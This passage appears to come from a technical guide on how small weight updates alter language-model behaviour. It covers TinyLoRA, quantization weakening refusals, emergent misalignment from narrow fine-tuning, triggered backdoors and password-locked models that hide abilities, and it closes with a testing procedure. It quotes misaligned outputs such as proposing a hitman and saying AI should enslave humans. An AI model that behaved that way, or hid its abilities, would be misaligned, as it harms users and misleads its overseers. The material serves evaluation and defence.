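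Zeng and Lee derive a bound of this general kind for adapters whose rank is too low for an exact match. The bound multiplies together the sizes of the matrices, each measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This measure can be far larger than the most a matrix stretches any input. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix that leaves every input unchanged has a size of 64, and multiplying 31 such sizes gives about 10^56. The bound covers only fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, and Zeng and Lee leave the corresponding problem for transformers to future work.

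These bounds prove that some step is small enough. In the 32-layer example with N = 2, keeping the change in the output below 0.01 requires a δ of about 10^−13. A single training step with a learning rate of 0.000001 can move a weight millions of times further than that.

### Early measurements of the two distances

In *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) trained an image classifier, tiny by current standards, and recorded how far its parameters moved and how far its outputs moved on a fixed set of images. They compared the two distances over single updates, full passes through the data, and the whole of training.

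The ratio of output change to parameter change was higher early in training, then fell and settled at about the time the error on new images stopped improving. For most of training, parameter and output changes between successive passes through the data were negatively correlated.

They also trained three copies from different random starting weights. The copies' weights started far apart and moved further apart, but their outputs started almost identical and changed in nearly the same way for the first part of training. So the distance between two sets of weights, whether large or small, is not a reliable sign of how differently they behave.

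A few hundred images were enough to estimate the distance in outputs to within a few percent, but this distance was an average over ordinary images, so it would miss a rare failure. Benjamin and colleagues also tried penalizing changes in a network's outputs on stored examples while it learned new tasks. This preserved an old task better than a well-known method that scales the penalty on each weight's change by that weight's entry on the diagonal of F, but a second weight-based method did even better.

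*How fine can fine-tuning be?* (Radiya-Dixit and Wang, 2020) measured how much fine-tuning changes the direction of the weights in BERT, an early language model with 109 million parameters. It took between 234 and 36,816 updates to teach the model tasks such as judging whether two sentences have the same meaning. On the paper's scale, 0.5 is a right angle, which is also the angle expected between two unrelated random sets of weights. Fine-tuning moved the weights by only 0.001 to 0.027, or less than 5 degrees, yet the model could now do a task it previously couldn't.

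In that case, a small movement clearly produced a useful new behavior. But Radiya-Dixit and Wang also taught BERT the same tasks by setting some of its weights to zero and leaving the others unchanged. They could zero between 1% and 40% of the weights with little loss of performance, and most of the resulting models were quite far from the original. So models that do a task about equally well can be close to the original weights or far from them.

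### Thirteen parameters

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that fits in 26 bytes and raised a language model's score on a set of math problems from 76% to 91%.

Their method, TinyLoRA, starts from the fact that any matrix W can be broken down into a set of input directions, a set of output directions, and numbers for how strongly W connects each pair. The method keeps only the strongest r pairs. The matrices V and U hold their input and output directions, and Σ holds the strengths. The new matrix is

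**W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ**

Each P is an r × r matrix of random numbers, which the researchers draw once and then freeze. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u. In the main experiments r is 2, so each P has four entries.

An ordinary adapter needs separate numbers for every matrix in the network. TinyLoRA lets many matrices share the same v, and if all of them share it, the whole update can be a single number. Changing v can still shift every entry of every matrix that uses it, in a pattern fixed by U, Σ, V and P. An update with few bytes and few trained parameters can therefore change a huge number of weights.

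Morris and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 7.6 billion weights that was already trained to follow instructions. They trained it on 7,500 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, going through the problems three times with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO and using four answers to each problem.

Accuracy on held-out problems reached 91% with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120. Training even one parameter raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions did much worse, reaching 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. It worked best with at least a million parameters.

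Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because the model needs to store less information in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. Like Turing's rewards and punishments, right-or-wrong marks carry little information, at most four bits for four answers. A written solution contains far more, including choices of wording that don't affect whether the answer is right, and supervised training pushes the model to reproduce all of it.

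They also trained on a harder set of problems and tested the model on six benchmarks. The scores below are percentages:

| Benchmark | No training | 13 parameters | 196 parameters | All 7.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| MATH500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
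| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

On average, training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion, and training 196 gave 87% of it. Training 13 parameters improved the Minerva Math score only slightly but almost doubled the AMC score. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 3.3% to 16.0% means solving about five problems instead of one.

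In the table, though, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, not 76%. Morris and colleagues took the table's figures for no training and full training from another paper, which tested the model in a different set-up. Against the higher baseline, training 13 parameters adds only 3.6 points. Some of the 15-point gain in the first experiment may therefore have come from the model adjusting to how that experiment posed or marked the problems. That would make it a smaller improvement in mathematics, but still a large change in behavior from 26 bytes.

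The result also depends heavily on the model. Meta's Llama models barely improved with fewer than five parameters, and generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen for the same performance. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, in which case Qwen may have had less to learn from the update. They also suggest that the model already had the required knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. (We return later to whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only brings them out.) All of their tests were in mathematics, so the result may not carry over to other subjects.

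Their results suggest that larger models aren't harder to change. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of their best performance. Morris and colleagues expect that training just a handful might be enough for many tasks in models with trillions of weights, although they didn't test any that large.

### Which parameters change

Later experiments give a better idea of how general the result is. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) applied TinyLoRA to ten models from four families, in 2,098 training runs. They mostly used base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions.

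Training just four parameters with GRPO raised the MATH500 score of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B by 6.9 points. Training 256 parameters raised it by 16.9 points, compared with 28.5 for an ordinary adapter with 81 million parameters. But comparable models from Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek gained at most 1.9 points with four parameters or fewer. A tiny update can make a large difference to some models, but there is no reason to expect this of every model.

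For the instruction-trained versions, Kulkarni and colleagues couldn't distinguish the gains from noise at these sizes. The Qwen version gained only 2.9 points even with the ordinary adapter, whereas Morris and colleagues report a 10-point gain on MATH500 from training 13 parameters. One possible reason is that Kulkarni and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, while Morris and colleagues allowed about three times as many in training. If much of the gain comes from learning to write longer solutions, the lower limit would remove that part of the gain.

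Kulkarni and colleagues also found good parameter values without using gradients. Their program proposes values, measures how many problems the model solves with them, and uses the results to choose the next values. With up to four parameters, this search matched or beat GRPO overall and used about 30% as much training computation. When an update has so few parameters, somebody who can load an adapter and run the model can search for a useful update without computing gradients.

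In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) kept the number of trained parameters fixed and varied which ones they trained. They froze one of the two matrices in a LoRA adapter and trained only a subset of the entries in the other. In some runs they picked the entries at random. In others they scored the entries using gradients from a small sample of examples and picked those with the highest scores. One of their two scoring rules estimates the diagonal of the Fisher matrix.

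Under reinforcement learning, the gain depended heavily on which entries were trained. Training 10,000 random entries raised the GSM8K score of the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B from 9.5% to 9.8%, while training 10,000 well-chosen entries raised it to 64.2%, slightly above the 62.8% from training the full adapter. On MATH500, the 7-billion-weight model rose from 53.6% to 55.2% with 50,000 random entries and to 76.0% with 50,000 chosen ones. Choosing the entries took less than ten seconds.

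Under supervised fine-tuning, random entries worked almost as well as chosen ones. On a group of instruction-following benchmarks, the same small model improved from 53.0% to 61.6% with random entries and to 62.1% with chosen ones.

Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the contrast to how steady the gradients are. In supervised training, the gradient points in much the same direction from one step to the next, so almost any entry keeps moving the same way. In reinforcement learning, successive gradients are nearly at right angles, and the movements of most entries cancel out. Only a small minority keep moving in the same direction. An update restricted to the other entries moves them very little overall, even if it has thousands of parameters.

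Parameter count alone would rank these updates in the wrong order, since 10,000 random entries can fail when 13 numbers in a random pattern succeed. Each number in TinyLoRA changes many matrices at once, along the directions in which those matrices already act most strongly, whereas a randomly chosen adapter entry changes only one matrix, probably in an unimportant direction.

Sehanobish and Lovering found smaller differences in models already trained to follow instructions. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 82.9% on GSM8K and reached 83.4% with random entries and 86.2% with chosen ones. So how well random placement works depends on the model, the training method, and how much the model still has to gain.

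### Safety under small weight changes

These experiments all measured improvements, but small weight changes can also make a model less safe, because its refusal of harmful requests can depend on very few weights.

Weight changes can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends them to. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct after adding random noise to all its weights, and after quantization, which stores numbers less precisely to save memory. Neither change involves training examples. The researchers gave each version a set of harmful requests and used three automatic methods to judge how often it complied.

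Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the compliance rate from 10.7% to 21.0% according to the first method, 8.3% to 18.3% according to the second, and 13.3% to 22.8% according to the third. When Liu and colleagues also rounded the numbers passed between layers to 4 bits, the rates rose to between 25.7% and 41.3%.

The strongest random noise added to the weights raised the three rates to 16.7%, 22.3% and 28.3%. It also lowered average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks from 67.8% to 59.9%, so it is hard to know how much of the extra compliance reflects a specific weakness in refusal and how much comes from general damage to the model.

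Liu and colleagues suspect that safety training leaves a sharp boundary between refusing and complying, so a small change to the weights can switch the model between the two on a given request. Their results are consistent with this, but don't show how many weights the boundary depends on. After 100 more steps of safety training, the model with 4-bit weights complied with 9.0% of the requests instead of 21.0%, by the first method. The effect of a given amount of rounding therefore also depends on the model's prior training.

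Rounding the weights to 4 bits lowered accuracy on the ordinary tasks by only 2.5 points, but the model complied with about twice as many harmful requests. A developer who checked only the ordinary tasks would probably accept that loss of accuracy for a much smaller model, and wouldn't notice the increase in harmful compliance.

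## Test whether narrow training has narrow effects

Rounding changes nearly every weight a little, so it isn't very surprising that it damages refusals along with everything else. Fine-tuning on one task changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, even though it seems more contained than rounding. In the best-known experiment on the side effects of fine-tuning, researchers trained a model to write code with security holes, and the model also began recommending hitmen.

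### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant replies with code that contains a security vulnerability. For example, one reply copies a file as requested, then gives everyone on the machine permission to change the copy. The requests don't mention security, and the replies contain no comments or explanation.

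GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before it was fine-tuned on such code, but afterwards it did so on more than 80% of new coding requests. Betley and colleagues then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. It suggested that a bored user try the expired medicines in the cabinet, proposed a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband, and said that AI should enslave humans. With GPT-4.1, a later model, the rate was about 50%.

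Fine-tuning a model on a narrow flawed task can cause broad harmful behavior, which is called emergent misalignment. It doesn't require a large update, since researchers have produced it with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter.

To calculate the percentages, Betley and colleagues had another copy of GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. They discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence, so that gibberish wouldn't count as misaligned. They counted the remaining answers as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment.

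They also trained three kinds of comparison model:

- **Secure code.** These models learned from similar tasks with safe replies.
- **Educational context.** These models learned from the same insecure code, but the user explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, for example to teach a class.
- **Refusal removal.** These models learned to comply with harmful requests that GPT-4o would normally refuse.

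None of them became misaligned in the same broad way. The educational comparison is the most informative because it kept the same code and changed only the apparent reason for writing it.

The models trained on insecure code mostly kept refusing openly harmful requests but gave terrible advice in reply to innocent ones. A company that tested only refusals would probably have missed the problem.

The training data doesn't have to be code. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue thousands of number sequences, and then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the results with the instruction deleted. The data often featured numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. The resulting model gave misaligned answers most often when a question was formatted like the training data, starting with a few random numbers and ending with a request for a short comma-separated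 reply. Models trained on sequences that GPT-4o had written without the evil instruction gave few or no misaligned answers in every format.

Format also mattered for models trained on insecure code. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers inside a Python template, every model gave misaligned answers more often, including some that had seemed unaffected.

### Stopping early, and starting from a base model

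If broad misalignment appeared only late in training, a developer could avoid it by stopping earlier. To see when it appears, Betley and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model, on secure or insecure code and tested them every 10 steps. The two groups' coding behavior diverged before step 40, and their probabilities of choosing misaligned answers diverged at around step 40. After that, the models trained on insecure code became more likely to choose misaligned answers while they were still improving at the coding task, so stopping at step 40 would have left the task only partly learned.

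Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found much the same relationship with other datasets, with misalignment growing in most cases as the training loss fell. They also tried several learning-rate schedules on one model and one dataset of risky financial advice, hoping to teach the advice without causing broad misalignment. No schedule produced clearly better alignment at a similar or lower loss.

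Another possibility is that fine-tuning only undoes the model's earlier safety training. Betley and colleagues tested this with the base version of the Qwen model, which has had only pretraining. After fine-tuning on code, the model answered every question with code, so they placed each question inside a small web application that the model had to complete. The base models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, and those trained on secure code didn't. These models had no safety training to undo, so that can't be the whole explanation.

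The exact rate for base models is hard to interpret because an answer can arguably be both insecure code and emergent misalignment. One answer, for example, was web code that pops up the message "join my cult". Betley and colleagues raised the coherence threshold to 95 and checked the remaining answers by hand, but they still advise caution about the numbers.

### How the questions set the headline number

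The 20% figure for GPT-4o is an average over eight questions that the researchers selected. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that the original experiments also used a wider set of 48 questions, fixed in advance, and that the rate on those was 6%.

Both figures are correct. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 40% of the time to ten questions and never to ninety others. Its misalignment rate is 40% on the ten questions and 4% on all hundred. Real models are about this uneven. In one of Nadaf's experiments, the rate ranged from zero to nearly half, depending on the question.

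We can't predict from either figure how often a deployed coding assistant would misbehave. The rate might be lower because most of its users ask about code rather than about ruling the world, or higher because code-like formats make misaligned answers more likely.

A small set of questions can also miss a change altogether. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on insecure code and found an average rate of 0.00 on the same eight questions. But the models had become more likely to rely on demographic stereotypes when answering ambiguous questions about people, a change that none of the eight questions would reveal.

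### Two hundred economics answers

A reviewer might catch insecure code, but the training data in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) had no such visible flaw. Graham and colleagues wrote 200 questions about economics and answered each in three ways: right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced. The answers were dry, factually defensible and academic in tone, and they passed OpenAI's moderation. Graham and colleagues also used keyword filters and manual review to make sure no other topic had slipped in. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

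A language model judge compared each new model's answers with the original's on topics such as criminal justice, the environment, medicine and vacation planning. The right-leaning data moved answers on most topics to the right, and the left-leaning data moved them to the left. Answers to questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. The pattern also appeared on multiple-choice questions that needed no judge, and accuracy on grade-school math changed by at most one percentage point.

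Some individual answers were far more extreme than anything in the training data. Graham and colleagues asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?" The model trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers 28% of the time, while the original model never did. When they asked the left-leaning model for the best case for violent revolution, its answer was that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it.

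The datasets that most resemble ordinary company data had nearly as large an effect as the main economics data. Sixty-two questions about business and finance produced about three quarters of the shift that the main economics data did. Fifty workplace answers, written in the style of a human resources consultant, moved the model about 90% as far left as the left-leaning economics data did. The people who commission such datasets presumably wouldn't think of them as political.

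The balanced economics answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, perhaps because the original model leaned left of what Graham and colleagues considered balanced. Comparing the right-leaning model only with the original would therefore have overstated the effect of the slant in its training data. In Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google, the right-leaning data caused about a fifth of the shift it caused in GPT-4.1, and the left-leaning data caused about half. Because the researchers chose the topics by hand, they could detect only the shifts they thought to look for.

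Even a developer who suspects that a dataset will have side effects can't rely on intuition to predict what they will be. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model to prefer coastal sports teams, expecting it to become liberal, and another to prefer southern teams, expecting it to become conservative. Both models changed their political answers, but in similar ways and with no clear liberal or conservative lean.

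### Two explanations

Nadaf contrasts two explanations for why a lesson about one topic changes answers on every topic.

According to the *inference* account, training changes the model's estimate of what kind of author it is imitating. A pretrained model has learned to continue text by millions of people, and a person's traits tend to go together. Someone who quietly puts security holes in a stranger's code is more likely than average to give cruel advice. The model therefore predicts text better if it represents the author's character in one place and uses it across contexts. Training on thousands of unexplained vulnerabilities pushes that representation toward a malicious author, which also changes the model's answers about boredom and marriage. In the educational version, the request explains the insecure code, so there is much less reason for the representation to change.

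According to the *accumulation* account, the broad effects are a by-product of optimization. Each update moves the weights in whatever directions make insecure code more likely. Some of those directions also affect unrelated answers, and the side effects build up.

Both accounts could explain why different kinds of narrow training use the same parts of a network. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, by how strongly each head pushed the model toward misaligned answers. The same three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies.

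Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those from the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial one, and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports one. Replacing the outputs of random heads in the same layers reduced misaligned answers much less. The test used only nine prompts, so the sizes of these reductions are rough.

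We can tell the accounts apart more easily if we know whether the relevant structure exists before any bad training and whether misalignment can form without it.

### Nadaf's experiment

Nadaf intervened on the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Activations are the lists of numbers that the model's layers compute for each token. They depend on the text, unlike the weights, which stay the same for every input. In this model, each token has a list of 5,120 numbers that every layer takes as input and adds to.

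Nadaf first looked for the model's representation of a reckless character while its weights were still frozen. Nadaf had the model write a response under neutral instructions, then fed it the same response twice, once with instructions that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with instructions that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical both times, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. From many such differences, Nadaf extracted four main directions each for code, medicine, finance and sports. Each set of four directions spans a small subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activation space.

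The subspaces for the four fields overlapped far more than random subspaces would. The overlap between two fields, measured using squared cosines, averaged 51%, compared with an expected 4/5,120, or 0.08%, for random subspaces. About 82% of the core that the fields shared lay outside the corresponding core for writing style, so the directions don't just measure formality.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice. In some runs, the subspace was removed from the activations at every step of training, using the formula

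**h′ = h − UUᵀh**

Here h is a token's list of numbers, and the columns of U are the directions to remove, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. The product Uᵀh gives how far h extends along each direction, and multiplying that by U gives the part of h that lies along those directions, which can then be subtracted from h. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

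The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Removing the subspace lowered the rate to 0.0% on all 83 groups of test questions, while removing a random subspace of the same size lowered it only to 27.5%.

Nadaf also did the opposite, adding the reckless direction to the activations of the original model, which had no bad training. As the strength increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers were still coherent. A random direction at the same strengths had no such effect.

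The result that matters most for anyone hoping to make weight updates safe by restricting them is a negative one. Nadaf applied the same removal to the gradient, so that the trained matrices could not change along the subspace. The misaligned rate was 26.6%, against 26.7% without the restriction. One likely reason is that an update can change the weights in other directions, and the rest of the network then turns those changes into movement along the forbidden one. (The comparison isn't exact, because the gradient experiment trained two types of matrix and the activation experiment trained seven.)

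Removing the subspace after training was also less effective. When Nadaf removed it from the activations of an already misaligned model, misalignment fell by only about a third. Attempts to edit it out of the finished weights failed.

### How far the experiment settles the question

These results fit the inference account well. A representation of character existed before the bad training, misalignment didn't develop without it, and adding it was enough to produce misalignment. But there are several reasons for caution.

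Nadaf tested one model with 14 billion weights and fine-tuned it only with LoRA. The model had already been trained as an assistant, so we don't know whether the subspace comes from pretraining or from the assistant training.

The intervention that prevented the misalignment also eliminated the narrow behavior. It reduced how often the model gave the bad advice it was trained to give from about 90% of the time to zero. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all, not just its tendency to act like one everywhere. A company could not use this method to get a model that writes insecure code for security exercises but otherwise behaves normally.

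The educational comparison, which is the best evidence for the inference account, also failed to reproduce in this model's answers. Copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and copies trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Nadaf did find the expected difference in the first training update, which raised the probability of misaligned answers slightly more for insecure code than for the educational version. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two shared, and ordinary chat data had a stronger effect in the same direction than insecure code did. Much of the early change therefore looks like the general side effect that the accumulation account describes.

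The accounts also make different predictions about spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more fields. One predicts a larger effect because more fields are stronger evidence about the author, and the other predicts a smaller effect because side effects of any one kind are diluted. Nadaf measured the probabilities the model assigned to misaligned answers and found that training on four fields together had a somewhat larger effect than adding together four separately trained adapters. But when a judge scored the model's actual answers, training on the mixture did not make them reliably more misaligned than training on a single field.

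The cause may also vary with the data. Graham and colleagues suspect that their models took on specific personas, such as a professor with certain opinions, instead of simply becoming right-wing. They say they don't really know the mechanism yet.

### Judges, thresholds, answer length and lost ability

Several papers from 2026 question existing measurements of emergent misalignment. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same set of model answers with different judges and slightly different rules. The share judged misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

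One of the rules they varied was whether a score exactly on the threshold counts as misaligned. This matters because judges tend to reuse the same few scores. Nadaf's judge used only about ten values, so a rate based on a threshold of 30 mostly counted how often the judge gave one particular score. The judge's instructions may also matter. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the prompt describes the researcher as "worried it might be harmful for humans", which could encourage low scores.

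Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on data that was odd but harmless. After training on unpopular tastes in art and music, 5.9% of the model's coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% after training on toilet humor. A misalignment rate of 5% after another fine-tuning run may therefore reflect how unusual the data was rather than anything malicious in it.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar result with text written by people. They trained models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. So the effect isn't limited to model-written text, and training on good answers doesn't guarantee avoiding it.

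The critique about answer length applies more to recovery from misalignment than to misalignment itself. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model recovered after only 40 safe examples and then seemed immune to the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the first round of risky advice still misaligned the model, and the second round now did too.

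Loss of ability is a more serious alternative explanation. A model that has become worse at everything may give bad medical advice because it can no longer give good advice. Domingues and colleagues designed their study partly to address this. They fine-tuned each of eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior, including deception, flattery and dangerous instructions. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers.

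They reported each change as a share of the room left for the behavior to get worse:

**shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)**

If a behavior goes from 10% of answers to 28%, the shift is 0.18/0.90, or 0.2. The table gives averages over all thirteen datasets and the change in average score on three ability tests.

| Model | Average shift | Change in ability (percentage points) |
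|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

The most affected model also lost the most ability, so some of its shift may be incompetence. But three models in the middle of the table became clearly more misaligned while their test scores rose slightly. Controls fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers barely shifted, so fine-tuning on those prompts wasn't itself the cause.

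However, the effect is not consistent across models. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed on any dataset. Domingues and colleagues suggest that its unusual architecture may be the reason, because their adapters could reach the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers. They found no clear relationship between the effect and model size, whereas Betley and colleagues saw a stronger effect in larger models. Nadaf cites a study in which emergent misalignment largely failed to reproduce across open models. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so another run might change the order of results in the table.

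The critiques don't overturn the basic finding that narrow training can change behavior far outside its subject, even when ability is intact and a matched control shows no such change. They do cast doubt on the exact percentages. Comparing a 6% rate in one paper with a 12% rate in another makes little sense if the papers used different questions and different judges. Large differences within one experiment are much more reliable. For example, the same judge found 27.7% of answers misaligned in one of Nadaf's conditions and none in another, and a change in scoring rules is unlikely to explain that gap.

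### How to test an update for broad effects

Suppose the company has fine-tuned its coding assistant on 5,000 of its own bug fixes and wants to know whether anything else has changed. The experiments above suggest the following procedure.

1. **Train a matched benign control.** Use the same bug reports, the same settings and answers of about the same length, but with fixes that engineers have carefully reviewed. Keep the original model in the comparison too. The difference between the original and the control is the effect of fine-tuning on this kind of material at all, and the difference between the control and the update is the effect of these particular answers.

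2. **Choose unrelated questions before training.** They should cover many subjects and several kinds of bad behavior, and leave out anything close to bug fixing. Domingues and colleagues used about 400 questions for each behavior. Include innocent questions as well as harmful requests, because a model can refuse the harmful ones and still give dangerous answers to the innocent ones.

3. **Ask some of the same questions in the training format.** For this assistant, that means putting a question about medicine or money inside a bug report, or asking for the answer as a Python string. Behavior that doesn't appear in ordinary conversation may appear there.

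4. **Repeat the training with several random seeds.** Suppose three runs on the bug fixes give misaligned rates of 1%, 2% and 9%, and three control runs give 1%, 1% and 2%. A company that trained only once might see the 1% and conclude that the update was harmless. The version it plans to release needs its own test in any case, since another seed may behave differently.

5. **Score the answers in more than one way.** Use at least two judges and more than one threshold, and have people read a sample. Measure ability and coherence separately. Report each behavior by itself as well as the average. Domingues and colleagues found that when two fine-tuned models had identical rates on the eight standard questions, they usually still differed substantially on at least one behavior.

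The fewer answers a test collects, the higher the rate of misalignment it could miss. If the true misaligned rate is p, the chance of seeing no misaligned answers in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. Fifty answers to each of eight questions make 400 tries, so finding no misaligned answers is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%, or 7,500 misaligned answers per million similar requests. This bound applies only to those eight questions, and the rate may differ on others. With a fixed budget, it is therefore usually better to ask more questions than to collect more answers to each.

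Even a large set of questions will miss some changes. Betley and colleagues also trained models that gave misaligned answers only when a trigger, such as a specific word, appeared in the user's message. Such a model would pass every step above unless the testers happened to include the trigger.

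## Check for abilities that a small update can switch on

An ability, like a bad habit, can stay hidden until a trigger appears. Suppose the coding assistant can break into a server but, when asked, answers as if it couldn't. An update that contains nothing about break-ins might still switch that ability on. To judge whether an update adds only what it teaches, the company has to know what the model could already do.

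### Shown, hidden and absent abilities

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally defines several terms. A model exhibits an ability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For translation from French, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. The ability is hidden from any tester who doesn't know a prompt that works. Elicitation means bringing out a hidden ability.

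Suppose the company tests whether its assistant can translate programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. The assistant might already be able to do it. It might have learned COBOL in pretraining but reply with a summary of each program, perhaps because its later training rewarded summaries. Or it might never have seen any COBOL. An assistant that only writes summaries and one that knows no COBOL both score zero, but the first needs far less training to pass.

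*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses toy models of learning to explain why. Suppose the assistant has 1,024 equally likely ways to respond to a COBOL program, and translation is one of them. Singling out translation takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information, and one translated program contains far more than that. The answer to a four-way multiple-choice question carries at most 2 bits, so the assistant would need at least five such answers.

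Teaching the assistant COBOL from scratch takes much longer because the examples have to cover the whole language. If COBOL had 1,000 unrelated constructs and each example showed one at random, the assistant would need 1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), or about 7,500 examples on average, to see every construct at least once.

Donoway and colleagues measure how much useful information a model absorbs from its training examples as

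**excess description length = sum over examples of (loss just before training on that example − final loss on new examples)**

Suppose the loss starts at 3 bits per example and ends at 1. If it drops to 1 after the first example, the sum is 2 bits. If it falls steadily over 1,000 examples, the sum is about 1,000 bits, although the two finished models predict equally well.

*Bits That Count* applied this measure to real models, on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and in many cases a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counted trained parameters instead. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained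 model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

### Password-locked models

To find out whether fine-tuning reliably brings out hidden abilities, researchers need a model that they know has one. Greenblatt and colleagues built several in 2024. They trained each model on the same prompts with and without a password, so that it learned to give a strong model's answers when the password was present and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the models without the password to see how much of the hidden performance came back.

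For tasks that require a long answer, such as writing code or solving math problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full written answer is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorize, which fits the count of bits above.

Demonstrations from one part of a subject also restored performance on other parts. When the researchers locked one model on both coding and math, demonstrations of either tended to unlock both, even if each had its own password (although the locks were weaker in that case). The company's update could therefore restore an ability that none of its examples demonstrate. But demonstrations from a subject that the lock had never covered did little to restore performance.

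Elicitation was less reliable when the researchers had no good demonstrations. Training on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, produced a model that did better than Llama 7B but often much worse than it did with the password. This is a problem when testing a model whose hidden abilities exceed those of the people or models writing the examples.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but the model has to succeed occasionally so that there is something to reward. It restored most of the hidden coding ability, but did much worse on math when the locked model was imitating a model that almost never produced a right answer.

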